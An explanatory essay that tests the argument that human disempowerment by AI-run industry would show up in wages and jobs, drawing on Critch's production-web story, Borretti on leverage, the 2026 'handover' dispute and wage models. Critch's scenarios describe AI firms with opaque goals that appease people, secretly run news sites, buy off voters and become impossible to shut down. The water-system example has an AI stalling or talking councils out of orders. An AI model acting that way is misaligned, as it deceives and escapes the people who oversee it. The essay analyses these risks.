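# The argument that human economic decline under AI-run industry would show up in wages and employment

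## Stories of hidden decline and the reply that people would notice

In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the name "gradual disempowerment" to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence takes over the work people do in them. In their account, companies and governments hand work to AI systems because the systems do it better or more cheaply, and at some point the people nominally in charge can no longer change course. This can happen without the systems rebelling or deceiving anyone.

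In some versions of the idea, called hidden-decline stories, output and consumption rise while people lose control, meaning the ability to change what firms, markets and governments do, even when those institutions are pursuing something else. A common reply, the visibility argument, is that nobody could miss this. If machines pushed people out of the economy, wages would fall, jobs would disappear, prices and inequality would shift, and the people who lost out would fight it politically while they could still win.

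The worry behind the stories starts from the reasons institutions treat people tolerably well. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, summarises Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning. Economies and governments roughly serve human interests because people vote, because they buy things, and because firms and states need their labour and thinking. If firms and states no longer needed that labour and thinking, they would have less reason to serve people. People would still vote and buy things, and much of the dispute is about how well those two alone would protect human interests.

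### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a hidden-decline story in some detail in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing tech companies turn it into "management assistant" software, which analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that they can leave almost their whole job to it, even settling quarrels between staff.

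The software spreads through nearly every industry and takes over management jobs at various levels, sometimes the chief executive's. Firms that hold back fall behind. The heavily automated firms close deals faster and begin to trade a great deal with one another. They include materials, construction, property and utilities companies, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. This network, the production web, can run without input from companies outside it. One member then develops an engineering version of the software, which can upgrade the management version. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most firms in the web, and the workers have left "with very generous retirement packages".

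Goods are now plentiful and very cheap. Each company appears to be "maximizing production" in its own industry, but its real aim is encoded in a large, opaque set of numerical parameters left over from the early days of the software boom. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies' trade, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators struggle to work out how the companies make so much so cheaply, and auditors have no paper trail to follow because payments are no longer made in ordinary money. Even the board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

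The courts don't help either. Antitrust law, which restricts monopolies, relies heavily in the United States on the consumer welfare standard, under which a court asks whether a company's conduct hurts consumers, mostly through higher prices or worse products. These companies sell many good products at low prices, so it is hard to show that they harm consumers.

People eventually realise that the companies' objectives are at odds with human survival. By then the facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too important to basic needs for anyone to stop them. The companies have no further reason to appease anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits people. Resources that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, dwindle until humans die out.

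Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and it ends the same way. The phrase "robust agent-agnostic process" in the title refers to this. For example, if one person in a group walking to a restaurant gets distracted, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competition to produce is supposed to work the same way, whichever firm or profession goes first. This is a problem for the reply that people would notice, because people who want to protest need someone to protest against, and every company can truthfully say that it was only keeping up with the others.

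One reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, called it one of the most important ever written on the subject, but objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a company whose methods they dislike. The reviewer thought more work on the scenarios could deal with most of this. But customer backlash is a small version of the argument that people would notice, and the production web scenario doesn't account for it.

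### What the usual figures would show

Five ordinary economic measures bear on how hidden this decline would be, and an imaginary town of 1,000 adults is enough to explain most of them. In this town, 600 adults have jobs, 30 have none and are looking, and 370 are retired, studying or at home with children.

In a town of 1,000 adults, 600 have jobs and 30 are looking for one. The unemployment rate is the percentage of people working or looking for work who don't have a job, here 30 out of 630, or 4.8%. The participation rate is the percentage of all adults who are working or looking for work, here 63%. The labour share is the part of an economy's income that people receive for their work. If the town earns 50 million a year and 30 million of that is pay, its labour share is 60%. The rest is capital income, which people receive for owning things, such as rent, interest, dividends and profits.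 A real wage is pay measured by what it buys. A nurse who gets a 3% rise in a year when prices go up by 5% has taken a real pay cut of about 2%.

If 100 of the town's workers now accept generous retirement packages and don't look for other work, 500 people are working and 30 are looking. The unemployment rate rises from 4.8% to 5.7%, which looks like a mild slowdown, but the participation rate drops from 63% to 53%, a larger fall than a mild slowdown would cause. The labour share probably falls too, since machines now do work that the town's firms used to pay people for. Real wages could still rise for those who keep their jobs, because cheap goods make their pay go further.

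So the production web would show up in labour force participation and the labour share, even if unemployment and grocery prices looked fine. The retirement packages and low prices would remove much of the hardship that normally makes people care about such figures, but perhaps not all of it. The packages go to people who have jobs to give up, and Critch does not discuss the twenty-year-old who has never had one. Someone like that who looks for work and fails to find it counts as unemployed. For the decline to cause little alarm for a generation, payments would have to reach well beyond the workers whom the machines replace.

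In a faster version of the story, Critch directly addresses one price signal, house prices. The actors are decentralised autonomous organisations, in effect businesses that consist of software and trade on their own account. One of them builds free solar-powered homes, at first 10,000 a day and by the end of the year 100,000 a day, and house prices fall. In most countries that would infuriate homeowners, who are a large group of voters. The organisations give many of them free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to keep them from backing regulation, and "essentially all humans are very pleased". News sites that the organisations secretly run encourage this mood. Some officials do worry, but governments respond more slowly and with less coordination than they would to a pandemic, because the changes appear to be good news.

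Everyone affected knows that house prices have fallen, but nobody objects because the losers get more than they lost. It is less clear how far anyone could do this outside a story. A company that tries to buy off every homeowner has to know who they are, what would satisfy them and whether they will stay satisfied, and people can infer from the gifts that somebody expects them to object.

### Losing a share and losing a living

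Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes for people in such an economy. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps richer than ever, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is wealthy.

Some invented numbers show how people's consumption can rise while their share of the economy falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. People receive 60 of them, and the other 40 go to investment that people still direct. Some decades later it produces 1,000 units and people receive 120. They consume twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 60% to 12%, and AI-run companies now decide what happens to most of the remainder. A family looking at its own kitchen and holidays would see only the doubling. Kulveit and colleagues also remark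 that apparent prosperity may mask the shift.

Absolute disempowerment is much harder to overlook, because people notice when they are hungry. In the production web story, it comes late. For most of the story people are comfortable but losing influence, and shortages begin only after they have lost the means to do anything about them. If that order is right, the most obvious warning comes last. If real wages or living standards began to fall early, while firms still depended on human workers and governments could still shut a factory, the story's ending would be much less likely.

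80,000 Hours describes a similar order of events for Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. A financial firm whose AI trading system beats its human rivals feels successful, not disempowered, and its competitors copy it. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI system's advice and sees the share price fall sharply, because the system had the better strategy. Officials discover that they don't understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. Signs that the systems are drifting away from what is good for people might appear only after that. None of the earlier events needs to show up in pay or employment. They are failures of control, and the first people to encounter them are directors and civil servants, few of whom are likely to be short of money.

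### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the visibility argument has five premises:

1. People cannot lose control of the economy without also suffering an economic loss.
2. The loss moves wages, jobs, prices or inequality.
3. People notice the change and connect it to AI.
4. They demand a remedy.
5. The remedy comes in time, and it works.

Each premise builds on the previous one, so a gap at any step means the argument no longer rules out a hidden decline. The argument is seldom stated in full. Its defenders mostly argue for the last three premises, about noticing, demanding and repairing, and treat the first two as too obvious to need much defence.

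Relative disempowerment most directly threatens the first premise. If people can double their consumption and still lose control, then "loss" has to mean a smaller share of a bigger total, which is much less painful than a smaller income. The second premise looks safe wherever machines replace workers on a large scale, because employment figures would change. But a fall in wages is not quite the same as a fall in income. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that humans will stop earning wages but expects income from assets to keep flowing, though only to a small fraction of people.

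Davidson comes closest to stating the second half of the argument in one place. In an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup, he argues, it may be too late to respond by the time the danger is apparent, and powerful machines or people will be working hard against any response. Gradual disempowerment gives people time to understand it as it unfolds and to use advanced AI to help them respond. In the extreme case, if everyone faces absolute disempowerment, everyone has an enormous incentive to fix it. He concludes that most work on the problem can wait. He also labels his notes "very rough", the product of a couple of days with Kulveit and colleagues' paper, so they are closer to a first reaction than a settled case.

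Davidson's notes include another reason to believe the third premise, that people would notice. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies will presumably want truthful AI advisers, which would warn them that they were about to lose their power. Nobody would have to spot the trend in labour statistics. But the premise also requires the wider public to blame the right thing. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, observes in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that whether AI really caused a round of layoffs matters less than whom or what the public holds responsible. This can help the visibility argument, since people may blame AI before it has done much harm. But they may equally blame immigrants, foreign competitors or one unpopular chief executive while the automation continues.

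Most of the argument's supporters focus on the fourth premise, that people would demand a remedy. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when one would expect conflict. The political scientist Andy Hall, in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, expects voters to be "furious about being shut out of a booming" economy, and thinks they may well prevent the boom. If Hall is right, the first premise matters less than it seemed to, because comfortable people can still be angry about their share, and relative disempowerment could cause conflict even if nobody goes hungry.

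The fifth premise, that the remedy would work, usually rests on people's ability to vote. In *Automation and the billionaires*, the legal scholar McGaughey discusses the comparison between workers facing automation and horses facing the motor car. In 1908 a writer in the *Yale Law Journal* predicted that the public would probably go back to the carriage once the car had stopped being a fad. Horses lost their jobs anyway, though the change took 45 years even with the market left to itself. McGaughey argues that people are in a different position: "Unlike horses, we vote." *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar point while defending a proposal for "A-corps", companies with human owners through which AI agents would act. It responds to the objection that such companies would speed up human disempowerment by arguing that the safeguards will be political, since people will still be able to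 vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

This is legally true, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues worry that, even if elections continue, votes will have less and less effect on governments that no longer need their citizens' work. Changes in one part of society can also cause changes in others. 80,000 Hours points out that powerful economic actors have often swayed national governments. The 45 years offer little reassurance either, because they show that one technology spread slowly in one period, and horses would have lost out at any speed.

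Davidson ran the most useful test of the last three premises against his own position, by trying to build the strongest hidden-decline story he could. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with AI systems that do not seek power but do not quite serve their users. Many people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks. A minority keeps using truthful systems, and everyone else hears its warnings as an attack. The elites who might act together number in the hundreds and distrust one another. They are also not going to die, so their selfish reasons to act are weak, and new ideologies encourage them to believe that nothing of value is being lost.

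Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought cultural change on such a scale unlikely. He found it harder to believe that the same story could end with everybody dead, because people would see that coming and try hard to coordinate. So he is confident that people would respond if they expected absolute disempowerment, but much less confident if they expected to be disempowered and still comfortable.

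Even a strong response could come too late. In another variant of Critch's production web story, people appeal to their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments find no way to do so short of civil war.

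## Income and control are different things

The first premise of the visibility argument is that people cannot lose control of the economy without also losing economically. A person's place in the economy consists of at least four things, and the premise holds only if people cannot lose some of them while keeping the others. It sounds obvious because ordinary people's money and influence have mostly grown together in rich countries.

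Consumption is what people buy and use, and their income share is the fraction of the economy's total income they receive. Leverage is the power a group has because it can withhold something others need, such as work, taxes or military service. Control, as before, is the ability to make institutions change course. Economists have good measures of consumption and income shares, but no comparable measures of leverage or control.

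### Cases where they part

A retired engineer with a good pension may consume as much as she did when she worked, but she no longer has a job she can threaten to quit. Even so, Fernando Borretti writes in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that baby boomers, who no longer work, have more power than any other group in Western countries, because those who do the work and carry the weapons would rather avoid upheaval. So a group can keep control after it has given up the leverage that comes from work, but its position is less secure. As a commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out, a pensioner who loses her pension may starve because she can't fall back on a wage, as a worker who loses her savings can.

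A shareholder who owns 100 of a company's billion shares gets richer if the share price doubles, but she still has one ten-millionth of the votes. A citizen of an oil state can live well on public money and have little influence over a government that doesn't need his taxes. A film star's personal chef may earn more than a dock worker, but a strike by personal chefs would cause far less disruption than a dock strike, which would hold up ships and start to leave factories short of parts.

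Income can even arrive in a person's name without giving that person any say over it. Jan Kulveit, replying to Tom Davidson's notes, gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs in about the thirteenth century. The king could originally spend the money and largely control these taxes, but now he can do neither.

Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and after France executed Louis XVI, the remaining British kings had good reason to yield to Parliament. This is a fair objection to the idea that power slips away unnoticed, but it gives less support to the first premise. The later kings kept their castles, so anyone who judged the monarchy's power by the royal family's standard of living would have missed most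 of the change.

But these cases concern particular people or groups. The pensioner and the chef live in a society where others still work in the ports and power stations, whereas the visibility argument is about nearly everyone at once. For the premise to fail on that scale, most people would have to stay comfortable while hardly anyone had leverage.

### Keeping a job and losing the power to stop things

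Borretti describes how powerful people depend on everyone else. Factory workers can sabotage machines, truck drivers can halt the economy, police officers can stand back and let a protest topple the government, and soldiers can mutiny. However rich a ruler is, enough people can in effect veto the political order by withdrawing their cooperation. If AI runs the factories, drives the trucks and fights the wars, people lose that veto.

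Borretti's argument doesn't depend on mass unemployment. He borrows the economist Alex Imas's prediction that, as machines take over producing goods, people will move into jobs where customers want a human being, such as care, teaching, hospitality and the arts. These jobs might be nicer and pay better than the old ones. But Borretti thinks nothing would happen if all the podcasters in the world went on strike, or all the boutique fitness instructors, personal chefs or craft brewers.

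Podcasters are an easy case for Borretti's argument, but Imas's list also includes nurses and childcare workers. A nurses' strike is serious today partly because nobody else can do the work. If nursing jobs survive only because patients prefer a human, a strike would leave patients with machine nurses, which they would dislike but could live with. A childcare strike today puts pressure on employers by keeping parents away from work. If employers no longer needed those parents, the strike would put pressure only on the families. So Borretti's argument probably works for these jobs too, as long as machines can do them adequately. Where they can't, workers keep some leverage. Borretti says one of the likelier reasons his prediction might fail is that AI may remain excellent at some kinds of work and poor at others.

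He then tries to define power more exactly. A group is empowered, in his sense, if it has a say in the political order of its state. His first guess was that this takes violence and coordination, meaning weapons and the ability to act together. But voters in modern democracies have a say and generally don't threaten anyone with weapons. So he lets work take the place of violence:

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

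On Borretti's account, a group has power if and only if its members can coordinate and can either fight or withhold work that the state depends on. Medieval peasants grew all the food, so they had work to withhold, but they were too poor, illiterate and dispersed to organise. Workers in industrial societies can do both, because they can read, live close together in cities and still run the machines. People in a highly automated economy would be in constant contact with one another but would have no important work to withhold. Borretti expects them to lose the ability to coordinate and fight as well, because AI could watch every citizen closely enough to break up any organised resistance, and armed drones would defeat a revolt.

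The Soviet Union looks like a counterexample, since its people were literate, had fairly modern communications and did all the work, yet had no say in government. Borretti argues that surveillance and censorship stopped them from coordinating. He rejects the simpler explanation, that the state would have killed them if they had resisted, because by that reasoning no country would ever have become a democracy.

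Borretti admits that the formula is rough. Priests have had power in many societies without fighting or doing the kind of work he means. Pensioners don't fit well either, unless their power comes from the people who still work, which is roughly what he thinks.

Borretti is more troubled by a historical objection. Countries have tended to become more democratic as their workers moved from farms and factories into offices, but if service work gives people no material leverage, they should have become more authoritarian. He replies that the material part of the economy is equally vital whether services make up 5% of it or 95%. Services are about 80% of the French economy, and strikes in the other 20% can still paralyse the country. Office workers are in a sense free-riding on the leverage of truck drivers and dock workers.

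Borretti doesn't much like his own reply, because it is hard to falsify. It implies that a country could look fully democratic until machines replace the last truck driver. But part of the argument is easier to test than he suggests. If he is right, strikes should lose their force as ports, freight and power stations automate, well before any government takes advantage of it. A dock strike that would once have closed a port might only delay a few ships. The other part, that governments would then stop listening to people, is much harder to test in time for the answer to be useful.

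In this account, people lose leverage first, while employment and pay can still look healthy, and they lose control later, if at all. Borretti concedes that democracies might stay democratic without needing their voters, but he thinks they would do so mostly out of inertia and that the arrangement would be fragile. The first premise is therefore too strong as it stands. Economic loss is one way for people to lose control, but they could also lose it while they still had jobs and decent pay.

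### Whether handing over decisions is a loss at all

So far the argument has treated any transfer of decisions to machines as bad for the people who used to make them. Davidson disagrees. He thinks handing decisions to a well-aligned AI system, one that reliably pursues what the people it serves want, could "increase our effective control of the situation". He considers humans selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are the ones people would have wanted.

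People often get better results by delegating. Someone who hires a good lawyer and leaves the drafting to her is more likely to get the contract he wants than if he writes it himself. But getting what you want is slightly different from being able to change course. A client who could never dismiss his lawyer might still win every case, and he would have no reason to worry until they disagreed.

Kulveit's main reply was to ask whom the AI systems are aligned to. If a government's systems serve the state in general, he argued, the officials nominally in charge will end up as rubber stamps. If the systems serve particular people, such as the president, a republic turns into a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and adjust the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's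 formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Much of their disagreement is about whether a large institution has interests apart from those of the people in it. Kulveit thinks it does, and that the person at the top often serves the institution more than they control it.

One of Kulveit's co-authors added that people might give up control knowingly. A powerful person could accept a deal in which he is rich and influential for the next hundred years, and then his AI does as it pleases with everything he owned. If enough of his rivals take such deals, he may have to take one too to keep up. Nobody in this example suffers an economic loss during his lifetime.

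In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly over a similar issue, "handover". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes handover as humanity ceding control of its future to a godlike AI and living on in comfort. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let such an AI choose humanity's direction, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

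Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believed that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. People who hold this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with a handover of society.

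Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains that Amodei opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rival executives of using phrases like "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build.

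Five days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that handover is a bad solution but have no better one. He considers every alternative at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

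The OpenAI post also contains a direct answer to Davidson. In it, OpenAI warns that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is sensible, but it doesn't address Borretti's problem. Driving a truck is a task, and a company that automates it gives no one political authority. But governments listen to truck drivers partly because they can stop driving. A society could refuse to let AI govern anything and still remove most of its people's leverage by automating their tasks.

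The quarrel gives some support to the visibility argument, because the executives did not need a fall in wages to start arguing about authority. Politicians had noticed as well. According to Mills, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, said that week that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". People may therefore notice that they are losing control even if the first premise is false, but something other than their pay would have to alert them.

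### Telling delegation from loss

Whether a particular handover is harmless depends partly on whether people can reverse it, which they can check. Suppose a town lets an AI system run its water supply. The system finds leaks sooner than the old staff did, and bills fall. The council can still vote to take the job back, but if the engineers have retired and nobody else understands the pumps, doing so would leave the town without water. In practice, whether people can reverse a decision depends on how disruptive that would be, and the disruption tends to grow as they lose skills and equipment. The town could limit it by paying a few engineers to run the pumps by hand for a week each year.

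It is harder to find out whether the system obeys, because obedience looks the same as agreement when the council's orders match what the system would do anyway. The difference appears only when the council asks for something the system rates as a mistake, such as keeping an unprofitable pumping station open for a nearby village. The council is in charge if the system explains the cost and then keeps the station open, but not if it delays until the order is never carried out. The case is less clear if the system talks every new council out of the idea, because it may be manipulating them or it may be right, as a good human engineer sometimes is.

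Kulveit's question applies here too. A system can perfectly obey the company that supplied it and ignore the council, or obey the mayor and ignore everyone else. Hearing that the system follows instructions tells residents very little unless they also know who gives them.

People also need to understand enough to know when to object. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that in five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. A council in that position could keep every legal power to reverse the system's decisions but never see a reason to use it. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that actively represents their political interests. This could help a good deal, since each resident would have an expert to explain what the waterworks was doing and advise them whether to complain. But residents would have little reason to trust these experts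 if the company that runs the waterworks had also supplied them.

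## What automation does to wages in economic theory

The second premise of the visibility argument is that an economic loss would change wages, jobs, prices or inequality. In many economic models, automation raises wages, sometimes for a long time, while workers' share of income shrinks. Wages may therefore fail to show the loss, even though they look like the most reliable of these signs, since an employer who can buy a machine to do someone's job has little reason to keep paying her well.

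Total pay equals output multiplied by the labour share, so it can rise even as the share falls. The economist Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, points out that almost every model predicts a large rise in output and a large fall in the labour share under full automation. Whether total pay rises or falls depends on details that people with strong opinions often overlook.

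### Two small economies

Two invented economies show how much the details matter. In both, the amount of human work (L) stays at 1, while capital (K), which is equipment such as machines, computers and robots, rises from 1 to 100. Firms pay workers what one more unit of work would add to output, as in a competitive market.

In the first economy, people and machines are imperfect substitutes. Either can produce something alone, but each is more useful when there is plenty of the other:

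Y = (0.5·K^0.5 + 0.5·L^0.5)^2

When K is 1, output (Y) is 1 and the wage is 0.5, so workers receive half of output. When K is 100, the sum inside the brackets is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5, and output is 5.5 squared, or 30.25. The wage is half the sum in the brackets, or 2.75. Workers earn five and a half times as much, but their share of income has fallen from 50% to about 9%.

In the second economy, a robot can do exactly what a person can, so people and robots simply add up. But they all need land, and nobody can make more of it:

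Y = (K + L)^0.7

Because land is scarce, doubling the number of people and robots raises output by only about 62%. The wage is 0.7 × (K + L)^−0.3, so it falls from about 0.57 to 0.18 as K rises from 1 to 100, while output grows about sixteenfold. Landowners receive 30% of output throughout, so their income also grows about sixteenfold.

If land were unlimited, output in the second economy would be Y = K + L, and the wage would stay at 1 no matter how many robots there were.

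| Economy | Wage | Labour share | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect substitutes | 0.50 → 2.75 | 50% → 9% | 1 → 30 |
| Perfect substitutes, unlimited land | 1 → 1 | 50% → 1% | 2 → 101 |
| Perfect substitutes, fixed land | 0.57 → 0.18 | 35% → 0.7% | 1.6 → 25 |

If land is fixed, workers would notice the change in what their wages buy at the supermarket, but if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers, it would show up only in the national accounts. The labour share collapses in every row of the table, so it is a more reliable sign than wages, though few households would feel it.

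The same split appears in more elaborate models. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation always raises output per worker, but it raises wages only if AI and labour complement each other. They do in the version fitted to data, so wages rise there while income shifts towards the owners of capital. If AI can replace people perfectly, wages fall.

Some evidence suggests that wages and the labour share have moved in opposite directions in the past. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that a falling labour share accounted for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that a further fall would raise the average wage in all twelve rich countries they studied. The second estimate is fragile because it depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars or euros. Measuring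 capital in thousands of dollars instead would change the estimate and could reverse it. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. If the labour share falls because firms have gained the power to overcharge customers or underpay workers, they would expect wages to fall too.

### Why wages could rise first and collapse later

In the examples above, machines are either good or poor substitutes for people throughout. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) let this change as machines improve. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can do.

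They start by breaking jobs into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing that a student looks lost. They then rank the tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs. Adding up a spreadsheet needs hardly any, while walking over rough ground needs a great deal, although people find it easy. At any moment, machines or people can do the tasks below a certain level of complexity, but only people can do the tasks above it. This frontier moves up exponentially, as computing power has. The economy needs all the tasks, and a surplus of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

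Suppose there are 100 tasks, 1,000 machines and 100 workers. When machines can do 50 of the tasks, there are 20 machines for each of those and two workers for each of the rest. Workers are scarce, so employers pay them well. When machines can do 90 tasks, there are about 11 machines for each of those and ten workers for each of the remaining ten. When machines can do 91, workers are no longer scarcer than machines. Some workers go back to tasks that machines also do, and they earn what a machine earns.

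Using plentiful machines for more tasks affects the wage in two ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, but it also pushes workers into fewer tasks, where each extra worker adds less. The first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so the wage rises and then falls.

Wages can fall abruptly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, which also has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the wage climbs until machines can do slightly more than 80% of tasks, then drops by about 85% by the time they can do 91%. During the drop, output grows by roughly 30% and the labour share falls from about 80% to 9%. The wage ends up where it would have been without automation.

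The example holds the number of machines fixed, but people would respond to automation by building more of them. More machines per worker make workers scarce again, which pushes wages back up. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

In the long run, the effect of automation on wages depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity. It may have one, because a human brain can perform only so much computation. In that case machines can eventually do even the hardest task, and wages collapse to what it costs to use a machine for the same work, no matter how much people save and invest. If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain for people, and wages can rise forever as long as those tasks aren't automated too quickly.

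In Korinek and Suh's calibration, wages grow by about 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation makes wages grow faster, up to a rate of 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Beyond that it slows wage growth, and above 18% a year it makes wages collapse. These thresholds depend on illustrative settings for things like saving and depreciation, so they aren't forecasts. But they show why people could wrongly conclude from experience that more automation will always raise pay, since for a long time it would.

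Korinek and Suh also simulate four futures. In the first, automation continues at the 1% pace and wages keep rising. In the second, machines can do every task after 20 years, and wages grow slightly, then collapse shortly before that point. In the third, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In the last, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then recover around the ninth year, when the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) includes a simulation without new capital in which wages also rise at first, then fall as people are left with fewer tasks, eventually cancelling the gain.

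This result only partly supports the visibility argument. Nobody could miss an 85% pay cut, but it would come late for a political response. Wages would rise at first whether or not a collapse was coming, so rising wages would be poor evidence of safety. To know whether a collapse was coming, people would need to know how many difficult tasks were left to automate.

### Barnett and Trammell on when wages fall

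In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below the cost of staying alive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He says this is a forecast about wages, not welfare, because people could live on dividends, public payments or charity.

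He starts by imagining that every worker, tool and field on Earth is duplicated. Output would double, and nobody's wage would change. But if only the workers and tools were duplicated, each worker would have half as much land and would add less to output. Mass-produced AGI would be like a huge increase in the number of workers, without any new land.

For thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew faster than farming improved, and wages sank to subsistence. They didn't stay below that level for long, because people starved and the workforce shrank. AI workers would remove that floor because they need only energy, possibly less than a human body uses for the same work. Competition with them could therefore push wages below what a person needs for food.

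Barnett doesn't expect this to happen straight away. Wages might drop in the short run if AI systems multiply faster than railways and factories, but AI could also speed up construction and invention, and he thinks wages could well rise for many years after AGI arrives. He is pessimistic about wages once invention slows down. Productivity growth of 1% a year, sustained for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so progress has to slow at some point, and land and energy will still be scarce when it does.

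The essay *What about the horses* objects to Barnett's assumption that AI could replace people perfectly. Engines replaced horses that way, but horses, unlike people, couldn't use new technology or capital.

According to Trammell's post, full automation raises wages if people and machines remain at least slightly complementary and no natural resource limits production. Wages fall if machines are perfect substitutes for people and land or a similar resource is scarce. If machines are perfect substitutes but no resource is scarce, theory doesn't settle whether wages rise or fall. The result depends partly on how much capital it takes to build a robot. If robots are expensive compared with ordinary tools, much of the new wealth goes into tools, which make human workers more productive and raise their wages.

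Trammell also criticises Korinek and Suh's calculation that wages would settle at a low level if people and machines became perfect substitutes. The calculation keeps one number in the production formula fixed as this change happens. Trammell argues that they could just as reasonably have fixed a different number, which would have given a different wage. This weakens their estimate of how far wages would fall, but it doesn't by itself show that wages wouldn't fall.

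Barnett commented under the post that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own. This puzzled a reader, because Barnett seemed to think wages below subsistence were fairly likely, while Trammell made any fall sound as if it required an unusual combination of circumstances. Barnett replied that he found those circumstances plausible. Trammell said that he wasn't taking a stand and that he might be the more pessimistic of the two.

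His reason was that wages can also fall without any shortage of land, if investors stop buying tools for people. Suppose they can invest either in tools for workers or in factories that run without workers. If the factories become ten times as productive, investors will keep buying tools only where a tool earns ten times what it used to, and few tools will. In a simple version of Trammell's equation, workers end up with a hundredth as many tools and a tenth of their former wage. New technology that makes workers more productive could offset this, but it would have to improve almost as fast as the factories.

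Barnett's route depends on how scarce natural resources become. Trammell notes that only a small part of income currently goes to their owners, so he thinks scarcity is a weak force for now. Korinek and Suh's model suggests that a weak force may be enough to bring wages down. When 10% of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, wages in their mildest scenario peak after about ten years. After 25 years people earn no more than machines, even though they never run out of difficult tasks. In that version, automation is the only kind of technical progress. In another version AI also speeds up research, and wages rise rapidly along with output. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter eventually, but they did not combine them in one model.

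### Comparative advantage and the price of a machine's time

A common reassurance about jobs rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain if each specialises in what it gives up least to do, even when one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or plan 10 dinners in an hour, and a person can write one report or plan one dinner. The AI gives up ten reports for each dinner it plans, while the person gives up only one, so the person should plan the dinners. She has a job because of this comparative advantage, but it doesn't pay well. The AI could plan the same dinner in six minutes, so no customer will pay her more than the price of six minutes of the AI's time. If an hour of that time costs 10 cents, she can earn at most one cent an hour.

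Barnett likewise objects that comparative advantage implies people can always find something useful to do, but not that the work will pay enough to buy food. The essay *What will remain for people to do* gives comparative advantage as one of three reasons some paid work would survive, along with customers' taste for human service and moral limits on what machines should do. Barnett could accept that claim, since it concerns whether jobs will exist rather than how much they will pay.

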